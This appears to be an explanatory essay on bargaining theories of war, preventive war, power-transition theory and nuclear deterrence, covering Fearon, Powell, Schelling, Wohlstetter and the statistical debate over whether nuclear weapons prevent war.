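War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the fighting eventually produces. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats the central puzzle about war as why states that know how destructive war is fail to reach such a deal. Expecting to gain more than they lose does not fully explain why states fight, because a deal on similar terms would give both sides the gains without the losses. The absence of a world government leaves states free to fight, but it does not explain why they would choose fighting over a less destructive settlement.

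### The bargaining range

Fearon, a political scientist, imagines two players dividing $100. Instead of agreeing on a split, they can go to war, which costs each player $20 and gives each a 50 per cent chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player (0.5 × 100 − 20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

Suppose that states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, that A would win a war with probability p, and that war would do damage a to A and damage b to B. War is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so both prefer peace as long as A's share of the prize lies between p − a and p + b. This interval, called the bargaining range, has width a + b, so a more damaging war leaves more room for a deal.

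The result assumes that the prize can be divided and that leaders do not enjoy gambling. It also treats each state as a single actor, although the people who order a war often suffer few of its losses. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows that a ruling faction may choose a war that leaves its own country worse off if victory would improve the faction's chance of staying in power.

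### Why states miss a deal

Fearon finds three reasons rational states could still fail to agree. One is that they may have private information and reasons to bluff about it. If both players in the $100 example are certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of the $100 gives both that much. They could correct the mistake by comparing what they know about their forces, but a state that says it is strong may only be trying to get a better deal, and one that reveals its plans makes them less likely to work.

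Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War. In early 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at 50 per cent if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far its own army had improved. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply told them its army was stronger than they thought, and explaining how it meant to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

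A government can make a threat more believable by taking a step that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but such steps can bring war closer. Fearon also admits a gap in the evidence. If hidden military strength often caused wars, leaders who met a stubborn opponent should have concluded that the opponent was stronger than they had thought. He knows of no clear case in which they did, though they often revised their view of how willing the opponent was to fight.

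The prize may also be indivisible, like a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon finds this the least convincing of the three explanations, since states can usually add money or concessions on other issues to a deal. As late as 1898, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Powell argues that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. Two states could draw lots for the prize, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the losses of fighting, but the loser might refuse to hand it over.

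A shift in power creates a commitment problem, because a state cannot bind itself not to use power it will have later. Such problems can cause war even when neither side is hiding anything from the other. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. A large advantage to whoever attacks first creates a similar problem, because neither side can trust the other to wait.

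Powell thinks commitment problems explain some wars that private information cannot. A war caused by private information should become less likely as rivals learn about each other, but Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

### When a declining state attacks

Preventive war is the commitment problem that matters most when power is shifting. Suppose A is rising and B is declining. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ this year and will be p₂ from next year on. The prize yields benefits every year, and the discount factor d is the weight a state gives to next year's benefits relative to this year's. If d is 0.9, owning the prize forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 years of benefits. War costs B the equivalent of c years of benefits.

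B compares two options:

1. If B attacks now, it wins the whole prize with probability 1 − p₁, so attacking is worth (1 − p₁)/(1 − d) − c.
2. If B waits, the most that A can give it this year is the entire prize, worth 1.
3. From next year A is stronger and will demand as much as B will tolerate. That leaves B with only what a war would be worth to it by then, (1 − p₂)/(1 − d) − c, and B gives this a weight of d today.
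4. B attacks if the first amount is larger than the other two combined, which simplifies to d × p₂ − p₁ > (1 − d)² × c.

A, the rising power, would promise to stay moderate to avoid being attacked while it is weak. But B knows that A will have good reason to break the promise next year, when it is stronger. The peace terms B would have to accept then give it a reason to attack now, even if it does not fear an invasion.

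If d = 0.9 and A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 90 per cent, B attacks only if war costs it less than 4 years' worth of the prize, or 40 per cent of the prize's total value. This is because attacking is worth 5 − c, while waiting is worth at least 1, since the worst peace leaves B with nothing from next year on. The formula puts the limit far too high, at 31 years' worth (0.31 on the left side, divided by (1 − d)² = 0.01), or about three times the prize's total value, because it allows A to demand more than there is to take.

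For a smaller rise, from 50 to 60 per cent, the formula works as it stands and also gives 4. Below that, the threshold falls quickly:

| A's chance of winning from next year (now 50%) | War cost above which B does not attack |
|---|---|
| 55% | zero: B never attacks |
| 57% | 1.3 years' worth |
| 58% | 2.2 years' worth |
| 60% or more | 4 years' worth |

Larger shifts matter more in Powell's version, in which the declining state makes the offers and both states care almost as much about the distant future as about the present. There, a rise from 50 to 90 per cent leads to war unless fighting would destroy more than 29 per cent of the prize. For a rise from 50 to 60 per cent, the threshold is 9 per cent.

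The speed of the shift matters too. Suppose A's chance of winning still climbs from 50 to 90 per cent, but by four points a year over ten years. With d = 0.9, B never attacks, even if war does no damage. Waiting one year reduces the value of B's option to fight from 5 to about 4.1. A can make up for that loss by letting B have the prize for the year, which is worth 1. If the whole rise comes at once, B loses 4.1 by waiting and A can still offer only 1. How slow a shift must be to prevent war depends on how far ahead leaders look. With d = 0.99, even four points a year would make it worthwhile for B to attack if war did little damage.

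China's growth has taken decades, which gives the United States a weaker motive for preventive war than a sudden leap in power would. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) considers whether advanced AI could produce such a leap and tempt a rival to attack.

A rising state can sometimes remove its rivals' motive for war by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European custom of "compensation" as an example. Under this custom, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some as well. This works only if the state can transfer the source of its power, as it can with a province but not with a fast-growing economy.

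### Germany's fear of Russia in 1914

Fearon's conditions can be present for years without a war. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that they are necessary but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. A few cases therefore cannot prove the theory, but they can show whether leaders reasoned as it assumes.

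German leaders went to war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing power. Russia was enlarging its army and building railways towards its western border, and German generals expected it to be too strong to beat by about 1917. Fearon points out that a stronger Russia could have done harm without invading anyone, by backing the Slavs of the Balkans more aggressively. German and Austrian leaders feared that this would break up Austria-Hungary. Austria could not have relied on a Russian promise of restraint, because it would have been too weak to respond if a stronger Russia broke it.

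But German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria crush Serbia. When the Russian foreign minister warned on 21 July that his country would not tolerate threats against Serbia, they discounted the warning because they had expected Russia to bluster. Fearon concludes that fear of decline made Germany readier to risk war, while private information helped bring it about. Mobilisation timetables added pressure late in the crisis.

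The historian A. J. P. Taylor judged that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Jack Levy, who compiled the standard list of great-power wars, thinks that preventive motives are rarely enough by themselves to cause a war.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only state with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Few shifts in power have been as large or as easy to foresee, so this is a hard case for the theory. Some Americans did see a reason to attack before the shift, as the theory predicts. In early 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, argued that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons.

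President Truman's government never adopted preventive war, and its strategy paper of April 1950, NSC 68, explicitly rejected it. The paper argued that most Americans would find such an attack morally repugnant and that it was unlikely to work. A military review in May 1949 had estimated that bombing 70 Soviet cities would reduce the country's industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself force a surrender, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in the meantime. Before the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, the shift in power had also seemed further off than it was, because American intelligence thought 1953 the most likely year for a Soviet bomb.

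In the model's terms, war would have brought heavy losses, victory was uncertain and the decline seemed years away. The American decision is therefore consistent with the theory, but supports it only weakly. Nobody can measure the chance of winning or the losses from war precisely, so someone who already knows the outcome can nearly always find values that fit it. The model also leaves out moral revulsion, unless one counts it as one of those losses.

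The temptation continued after the monopoly ended. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the country to war or dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether they had a duty "to initiate war at the most propitious moment". Eisenhower seems to have believed that deterrence would work, but he was concerned about the cost of maintaining it. Powell treats this cost as a separate cause of war, since a state may attack because one war looks cheaper than arming forever.

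### American planning against China's bomb

In the early 1960s the United States considered stopping China from getting the bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000) reconstructs the episode from declassified documents. President Kennedy feared that a Chinese test would be the worst event of the decade, and he wondered aloud about sending an unmarked aircraft to destroy the facilities. His officials drew up contingency plans for air strikes and discussed a commando raid with Taiwan's government. They also sought Soviet help, which Khrushchev refused. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later dismissed all this as talk, but the documents show that he led the effort.

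Kennedy's officials explored these options before anyone had thoroughly analysed how much a Chinese bomb would matter. Robert Johnson of the State Department did that analysis in late 1963 and concluded that a Chinese bomb would neither seriously threaten American interests nor change the balance of power in East Asia. Attacking without Soviet support would also do the United States serious political damage. *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (The Diplomat, 2017) quotes the study's judgement that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove the basic asymmetry between the two countries. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, received the study favourably.

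Bundy was still drawn to using force, but by the late summer of 1964 President Lyndon Johnson was campaigning for election and wanted no confrontation. China tested its bomb on 16 October. The bomb used enriched uranium, which startled American analysts who had expected plutonium. An attack planned on such poor intelligence might well have missed important facilities.

This outcome fits the preventive-war condition better than the outcome of 1945–49 does, because officials weighed the quantities in the formula. They came to expect that China's programme would shift power only slightly and that a strike would do serious political damage, and they did not attack. The facts about the programme hardly changed in the meantime, so the decision depended largely on how officials estimated its effects. A more alarming study might have strengthened the case for a strike.

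### Power-transition theory

Power-transition theory holds that war is most likely when a rising state catches up with the dominant one and is dissatisfied with the order the dominant state has built. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski introduced the theory in 1958 and later developed it with Jacek Kugler. ICAS's *The Problem with the Thucydides Trap* points out that the theory differs from the better-known idea that a ruling power fights because it is afraid.

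Fearon's model supports the second account more than the first. A rising state gains by waiting, since it will be able to demand more later without a war, so the declining state has the motive to attack. A dissatisfied challenger might still fight early to prove its strength if others underestimate it, but the cause of that war would be private information.

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, popularised the second account as "Thucydides's Trap". The name comes from the ancient Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. *‘Thucydides’ Trap’* (de Guzman, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping asked President Trump in May 2026 whether their countries could avoid the trap. Xi said in Washington that September that it "can be overcome", according to *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap* (Wang,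 2026).

Allison's main evidence is the *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from his project at Harvard's Belfer Center. It lists 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a major rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. The exceptions are Spain's challenge to Portugal, the United States' to Britain, the Soviet Union's to the United States, and Germany's to Britain and France after the Cold War. Hanania (2021) notes that a naive reading would put the chance of war between the United States and China at about 75 per cent.

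The choice of cases is the weakest part of the argument. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* says that the project sought every case rather than a sample, which would rule out selection bias. It also says that national power has no agreed measure, so the researchers relied on historians' judgements about which powers were rising and which were ruling. A group at New York University that re-examined the project found no measurable definition of "rising" or "ruling", without which nobody can check whether the list of cases is complete.

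The political scientist Steve Chan, writing for RSIS (2019), a school of international studies in Singapore, objects that the list mixes unlike cases and omits others. He argues that changing a few cases could greatly alter the result. Adding four peaceful transitions, for example, would lower the share ending in war from 75 to 60 per cent. The cases are also not all independent, since Germany's and Japan's challenges both ended in the Second World War.

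A count of transitions also cannot show that transitions cause war, because it includes no comparison with great powers whose relative strength was stable. Such powers often fought too, especially before 1800. Some cases also span long periods. The wars listed for the Ottoman challenge to the Habsburgs run from 1526 to 1699, and two neighbouring empires of that era would probably have fought at some point in 173 years regardless of which was rising.

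Other features of the cases may explain the wars as well as rising power does. *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap*, an article in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, finds that nine of the ten cases involving alliances ended in war, compared with three of the six cases without them. The gap is suggestive, but chance alone would produce one at least as large in the same direction about 12 per cent of the time.

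Chan adds that China fought the United States in Korea long before anyone expected it to catch up, so a power transition is not necessary for war, and the peaceful cases show that it is not sufficient. In *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* (2021) he also criticises Allison for not making clear how a transition leads to war. Fearon's model offers an explanation, but it implies that a slow transition between patient negotiators need not be dangerous. Allison's list cannot test this because it treats all transitions alike. Only two of Allison's 16 cases came after the invention of the atomic bomb. Both ended peacefully, though in one of them the rivals were allies.

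## Secure retaliation and why it discourages a first strike

In Fearon's model of bargaining, one side wins a war and takes the prize. With nuclear weapons, however, a state whose army is losing can still destroy the winner's cities. The thesis of the nuclear revolution is that this ability has changed what military strength can achieve. The thesis holds only if enough of a state's weapons would survive an attack.

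### Devastation without victory

In most earlier wars, an army had to defeat the opposing army before it could do the most harm to the enemy's civilians. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling gives the example of the First World War, in which the Allies could not inflict decisive suffering on Germany until they had defeated its army. A state with nuclear missiles can devastate an enemy without first defeating its forces, so winning on the battlefield no longer protects a country from such an attack.

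Killing on the scale of a nuclear war was already possible without nuclear weapons. Schelling argues that the United States could probably have exterminated the population of a defenceless Japan in 1945 without atomic bombs, given enough time and persistence. With nuclear weapons, killing on that scale can happen within hours, which leaves little time to negotiate an end to it, and the losing side can do it too.

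In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Robert Jervis notes that Britain and France came out of the Second World War worse off than they went in, but better off than if Hitler had prevailed, so it made sense for them to fight. An all-out nuclear war, he argues, would leave a country worse off than if it had let its enemy prevail. He therefore objects to a secret 1972 White House memorandum that called American forces sufficient if the United States would emerge from a nuclear war in better shape than the Soviet Union. A government could meet that standard and still wish it had made the concessions that would have avoided the war.

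A missile defence would have to be almost perfect to prevent retaliation. If it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each of 200 incoming warheads, ten get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 200 is about 1 in 28,500. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon adds that a state facing a very good missile defence could deliver its bombs some other way, such as by underwater drone or by smuggling them in beforehand. American missile defence seems to be one reason Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range.

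Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945 such a country would have needed a strong ally to resist a determined great power, but nuclear forces now make North Korea quite secure against invasion. Its conventional missiles could also do terrible damage to Seoul, so its nuclear forces may not be the only deterrent.

### Why possessing the weapons is not enough

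*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued that deterrence requires second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and that matching the enemy's bombers and missiles does not guarantee it. Many strategists of the 1950s believed instead that two nuclear-armed states would deter each other automatically. Wohlstetter worked at RAND, which advised the US Air Force, and his essay reached a wide readership when *Foreign Affairs* published a version in January 1959.

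The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that attacking the United States would be folly even if the Russians had 10,000 nuclear missiles and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the Russians could aim a huge number of missiles at each bomber. Even if the bombers were kept at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand almost anything short of a direct hit, a bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving.

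Surviving an attack is only one of six requirements that Wohlstetter identified for a retaliatory force. The force must also operate safely and affordably in peacetime, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past air defences and destroy its targets despite any shelters. Weapons that meet one requirement may fail another. Wohlstetter expected missile submarines to survive well, for instance, but warned that an enemy could jam their communications or destroy the centres that send their orders.

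Wohlstetter feared that at times during the 1960s the United States might be unable to deter an attack. The Soviet Union built long-range missiles more slowly than many Americans expected, and by the middle of the decade the United States had hundreds of its own in hardened silos and on submarines. This outcome is consistent with his view that deterrence was feasible if governments worked at it.

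### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Vulnerable weapons are dangerous even when both governments want peace. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, explains why, and he developed the argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), a book first published in 1960. He imagines a householder with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Between states, the reasoning runs as follows:

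1. Both sides prefer peace to any war, including one they win by surprise.
2. If war comes, each would much rather strike first than be struck.
3. Each sees some chance that the other will attack anyway, through misjudgement, madness or accident.
4. Each knows that the other has the same worry and might attack in self-defence, which is a further reason to strike first.

Schelling assigns a value of 1 to peace, h to making a successful surprise attack, −h to suffering one, and 0 to a war in which both sides strike at once. If the other side intends to keep the peace but has a probability P of attacking by mistake or irrationally, waiting is worth (1 − P) − P × h and attacking is worth (1 − P) × h. Waiting is therefore better as long as P is below 1 − h. If h is 0.5, waiting is better until the chance of such an attack reaches 50 per cent. If h is 0.95, because a surprise attack would almost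 wipe out the enemy's forces, a chance of just over 5 per cent is enough to make both sides attack.

The model also produced a result Schelling had not expected. If both sides calculate coolly and know each other's P, the endless regress of "he thinks that I think" does not add to the danger, because whether an attack is justified depends only on whether P is high enough.

When governments depend on imperfect warning systems, each side's fear of attack increases the other's. A government that becomes more worried about a surprise attack will accept weaker evidence that one has begun. That makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm, which gives its rival good reason to worry more and to accept weaker evidence too. Each side's adjustment is sensible, but both are in more danger than if neither had made it.

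Survivable forces break this cycle by making surprise less useful. If a surprise attack succeeds only with probability Q, its value falls from h to Q × h, and peace holds if P is below 1 − Q × h. With h at 0.95 and Q at 10 per cent, the tolerable P rises from 5 per cent to about 90 per cent. This probably understates the benefit, because the model counts a failed surprise attack as a draw, whereas a real attacker would suffer retaliation. A government whose weapons can survive an attack also has less need to act on an ambiguous warning.

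This logic leads to some odd conclusions. A state can gain by helping its rival protect its weapons, much as a business partner might buy the other partner a padlock for the shared vault. Schelling considered missile submarines reassuring because they were hard to destroy and, with the inaccurate missiles of the time, suited to attacking cities and not other missiles. Larger arsenals can also be safer than small ones. He supposes that each missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying one enemy missile, and that a state needs 100 survivors to deter an attack:

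| Missiles the defender has | Missiles the attacker must fire to leave fewer than 100 |
|---|---|
| 200 | just over 200 |
| 400 | more than 800 |
| 800 | more than 2,400 |

The table assumes one warhead per missile. Larger numbers give much less protection if each missile carries several.

### How hard it is to destroy everything

Suppose an attacker faces 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each submarine and a 98 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. These odds are far better than any known force could achieve. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying every submarine is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, and the chance of destroying every launcher is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent. The chance of destroying all 110 is only about 8 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95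 per cent chance of destroying each weapon.

A first strike that missed even one submarine could be disastrous for the attacker. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

The 8 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption that each attempt to destroy a weapon succeeds or fails independently of the others. If all the submarines share a flaw, a new sensor, perhaps one that uses AI to interpret its data, might find all of them or none. If the attempts succeeded or failed together, the chance of destroying every weapon could be as high as 95 per cent, even with the same odds for each one.

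Weapons can also share a weakness in their command links. Suppose that an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of cutting the link that carries launch orders, and that no crew can fire without an order. The attacker's chance of avoiding retaliation rises from 8 to 91 per cent, even though it has become no better at finding weapons. A state therefore benefits from having several kinds of weapon and several ways to send them orders.

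Fearon doubts that cutting communications would be enough to prevent retaliation, because the effect would probably be temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications were restored. States can also arrange for their forces to retaliate if they lose contact with their leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe Dead Hand, a Soviet system designed to pass launch authority to a lower-level officer if it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership.

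An attacker also cannot know its odds of success precisely. A disarming strike involves thousands of steps, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy. Fearon thinks this uncertainty would discourage most leaders, and he is probably right. But Wohlstetter had warned against assuming that an attacker is as uncertain as its victim, since the attacker chooses the moment and may know far more about its own missiles.

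### Why anyone would believe the threat

Retaliating after an all-out attack would not undo the destruction, but few people doubt that a government would do it, as Preble and Ruiz (2026) point out in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*. A threat to start a nuclear war over something less than the government's own survival is much harder to believe. During the Cold War, for example, America's allies wondered whether the United States would sacrifice Boston to save Berlin.

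A state that cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still take steps that make one more likely, through accident, panic, misunderstanding or a commander who exceeds orders. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Similarly, someone in a rowing boat who threatens to tip it over unless the other passenger rows will not be believed, but if he starts rocking the boat, the danger is real even if neither of them wants to drown.

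In his account of brinkmanship, Schelling compares the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery, so neither the people on it nor those watching can tell exactly how great the danger is. A clifftop is the wrong comparison because someone standing there can look down and decide whether to jump.

West Berlin was the hardest test of American threats. It lay deep inside East Germany, surrounded by much stronger forces. Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* recounts how planners struggled to decide what a president should do if the enemy destroyed an American division on the road to the city. Schelling thought an armoured column sent to Berlin could put pressure on Moscow even if it was unlikely to win the battle. The fighting would expose both sides to a risk of general war that neither fully controlled, and the Soviet leaders could end that risk by reopening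 the road.

If a threat that carries a one-in-twenty chance of war fails, both sides still have a 95 per cent chance of avoiding war. But if the threat creates a continuing risk of 1 per cent a week, the chance of war grows to almost 10 per cent after ten weeks and about 41 per cent after a year, so such a threat makes sense only if the other side can comply quickly.

Evidence on whether automated nuclear threats work is limited. Schwartz and Horowitz gave more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 citizens a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. When a computer would carry out the threat automatically, citizens were 13 percentage points more likely to believe it. Members of parliament were 9 points more likely to favour backing down, although on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz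 and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their own estimates, which would fit Schelling's idea that uncertainty can intimidate. However, people answering a survey may behave differently from leaders in a crisis.

Deterrence can also fail, because the danger of losing control will not deter a leader who wrongly feels in control. Jervis cites research by Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who found that states that challenged deterrence had nearly always believed they could calculate and control the risks.

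### An auction in risk

Fearon compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions. Each side in effect bids by accepting more risk of escalation, and a side that is losing on the battlefield can keep bidding. Resolve therefore matters at least as much as conventional strength, unlike in a wrestling match, where the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result.

Suppose that a state gains v if its rival backs down, loses D if the crisis ends in nuclear war, and gets nothing if it backs down itself. Standing firm is worthwhile as long as the risk of war is below v/(v + D). If D is 1,000 and v is 10, the state will accept a risk of up to about 1 per cent. A rival with the same D that cares five times as much about winning (v = 50) will accept almost 5 per cent.

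Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on matters that Moscow considers vital. War is still possible if both sides care intensely about an issue, as they might over Taiwan, because both may keep taking greater risks until one leads to war.

### The case for nuclear superiority

Some scholars think the nuclear revolution thesis underestimates the value of a better arsenal. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States had achieved, or nearly achieved, the ability to disarm its rivals. By 2020 they were arguing that seeking nuclear advantages was rational. Brendan Green and Austin Long maintain that retaliatory forces are more vulnerable than the thesis assumes. Some historical evidence supports them. Winter-Levy notes that from the 1960s to the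 1980s the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits. Matthew Kroenig's *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018) is perhaps the most explicit defence of nuclear superiority.

Their combined case has four main premises:

1. Retaliation can be more or less destructive, depending on how many warheads survive and get through.
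2. A state with better counterforce weapons and defences can reduce the damage it would suffer, a goal known as damage limitation.
3. A state that expects to suffer less can accept more risk in a crisis.
4. Its rival knows this and is more likely to back down.

The auction model supports the third premise, because a state will accept more risk when its expected losses, D, are lower. But to match a rival that cares five times as much, the state would have to cut those losses by 80 per cent. Jervis would question even this calculation, because it treats 20 destroyed cities as a fifth as bad as 100, while a leader may regard both as unacceptable.

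Preble and Ruiz attack the second premise, arguing that rivals will not stand still while a state tries to gain the ability to disarm them. They also object that superiority confuses deterrence with compellence, which means using threats to make a rival do something or stop doing it. Weapons that prevent an attack may be of little use for extracting concessions. Kenneth Waltz, another defender of the nuclear revolution thesis, held that if no state can be confident of disarming another, comparing the size of their forces is irrelevant, according to The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*

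Another objection to weapons that limit damage follows from Schelling's model. They are most useful to the side that strikes first, so they increase the advantage of a surprise attack and make fear of one more likely to lead to war. Lieber and Press acknowledged in 2006 that a rival afraid of an American first strike might act rashly and bring on the war that American superiority was supposed to prevent.

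But the reply is incomplete, because Preble and Ruiz discuss only the deterrence of nuclear attacks on a state's own territory, where threats are easiest to believe. The case for superiority is stronger when a state wants to protect distant allies, since a threat to fight for Berlin or Taipei might be more credible if fewer American cities were at risk. The superpowers also spent heavily on counterforce throughout the Cold War. That is hard to reconcile with the view that leaders understood that the nuclear balance had stopped mattering, but it does not show that the spending gave them any influence.

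The issue still shapes policy. In 2023 a bipartisan American commission, which included Kroenig, concluded that the United States needed a nuclear force that was larger, different in composition, or both to face Russia and China.

The benefit of nuclear superiority depends on the size of the rival's arsenal. If an American strike destroyed 95 per cent of Russia's roughly 1,800 deployed warheads, about 90 would remain, and it is hard to see what goal would lead an American president to risk retaliation on that scale. The same success rate against North Korea's roughly 60 warheads would leave three. The United States could more plausibly limit the damage to itself in that case, though each remaining warhead could still destroy the centre of a city.

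## What the record since 1945 shows about nuclear deterrence

If states are discouraged from attacking an enemy that could still retaliate, nuclear-armed states should rarely fight each other, and any fighting between them should stay limited. The record since 1945 fits that prediction. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki, and no two nuclear-armed states have fought an all-out war. But the record would look much the same if these states had never had much reason to fight.

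### What would count as evidence

Nuclear weapons prevented a war only if fear of nuclear retaliation stopped a government that would otherwise have attacked. This is hard to establish because leaders rarely leave a record of attacks they never seriously considered, and those who did consider one usually had several reasons to hold back.

Counting wars cannot show how well nuclear weapons prevent them, because nuclear-armed states differ from others in many ways. The political scientists Bell and Miller (2013) point out that most pairs of nuclear-armed states are far apart, and that a war between great powers would be very destructive even without nuclear weapons. These differences make nuclear weapons look better at preventing war than they are. Another difference has the opposite effect. States in dangerous rivalries have the most reason to build the bomb, as Pakistan did after losing a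 war to India in 1971, so nuclear-armed pairs might well fight more than average if the weapons had no effect.

### Two studies that disagree

Most statistical studies compare how often different kinds of pairs of states come into conflict, counting each pair in each year as one observation. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) analyzed wars and lesser disputes separately. When both states had nuclear weapons, the odds of war fell steeply, but they took more risks in low-level clashes. When only one had them, both disputes and wars became more likely.

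Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, repeated Rauchhaus's analysis with the same data and code. The original results implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war than other pairs, a figure Bell and Miller traced to a computational error. Using methods they considered more suitable, they found that nuclear-armed pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars. These pairs were also no more prone to low-level clashes, once the analysis accounted for how often the same two states had clashed before they had nuclear weapons.

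Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict when only one state had nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states seemed to be quarrelling with new opponents as their interests expanded, rather than relying on the bomb for protection while they attacked stronger enemies. This result has not held up well either. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) shows that it depends on including every pair of states in the world and pooling them in one model. Other ways of handling the differences between pairs weaken the result and show instead that nuclear-armed states are less often the targets of military disputes. Beardsley and Asal's *Nuclear Weapons as Shields* (2009) had similarly found that, in international crises from 1945 to 2000, opponents of nuclear-armed states were more restrained in using violence, although crises were about as common as before.

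### Why so few cases leave the answer open

*No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) shows how little evidence these studies have. Its data for 1954 to 2010 contain 566,221 observations, of which 1,115 come from pairs of nuclear-armed states. There were only 44 such pairs, and 25 of them had no military conflict. Some were allies, such as Britain and France, and others, such as China and Israel, had little to fight about.

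The result therefore depends on which pairs of states are counted and what rate of war is assumed for them. If the average pair of states has a 1-in-5,000 chance of going to war in a given year, the 1,115 observations should contain about 0.2 wars. One war did occur, at Kargil in 1999, which makes nuclear weapons look slightly dangerous. But most pairs of states, such as Botswana and Costa Rica, would not fight whatever weapons they had. Suppose instead that only the five nuclear-armed pairs with the most conflict are counted, and that rivals like these would normally have a 2 per cent chance of war each year. Their 193 observations should contain about four wars, so a single war makes the weapons look protective. Even then, if the weapons had no effect, there would be about a 10 per cent chance of seeing one war or none.

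Bailo and Goldsmith tried to build a better comparison with a method called synthetic control:

1. They took a pair of rivals and its record of conflict before both had nuclear weapons.
2. They searched for a weighted mixture of other pairs whose record over the same years matched it closely.
3. They followed the mixture into later years, as an estimate of how much the rivals would have fought if they had not both had the bomb.
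4. They compared that estimate with what happened.

Only three pairs had enough data. India and Pakistan clashed more after 1990 than their mixture did, China and India clashed less after 1988, and North Korea and the United States showed no clear increase after 2006. The first two results fit Powell's theory that nuclear weapons embolden a state that is weaker than its rival but cares more about the dispute, as Pakistan does over Kashmir. North Korea should have become more aggressive for the same reason, but the data cover only a few years after its first test. The method also works best when the mixture closely matches the earlier record, which is difficult for events as rare as armed conflict.

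Studies of who wins nuclear crises have the same weakness. Kroenig, who defends nuclear superiority, reported in 2013 that the side with the larger arsenal tends to prevail. Higgins et al. kept his classification of the crises but recalculated the uncertainty, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. In their own analysis, an arsenal's ability to survive an attack had a more consistent effect than its size, but they consider this finding tentative because nuclear crises are so rare.

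### The stability-instability paradox

Rauchhaus's finding of fewer wars but more small clashes matches an idea that the political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in 1965. If two states are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each has less reason to fear that a limited conventional attack will lead to one. Stability at the nuclear level could then make violence at lower levels more likely, which scholars call the stability-instability paradox.

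If Snyder was right, safer nuclear forces make conventional war more likely. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a formal model in which a temptation to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely, because both sides avoid any fight that might trigger a nuclear attack. Jervis doubted that safer forces raise the risk of conventional war much, since even a limited war can get out of control.

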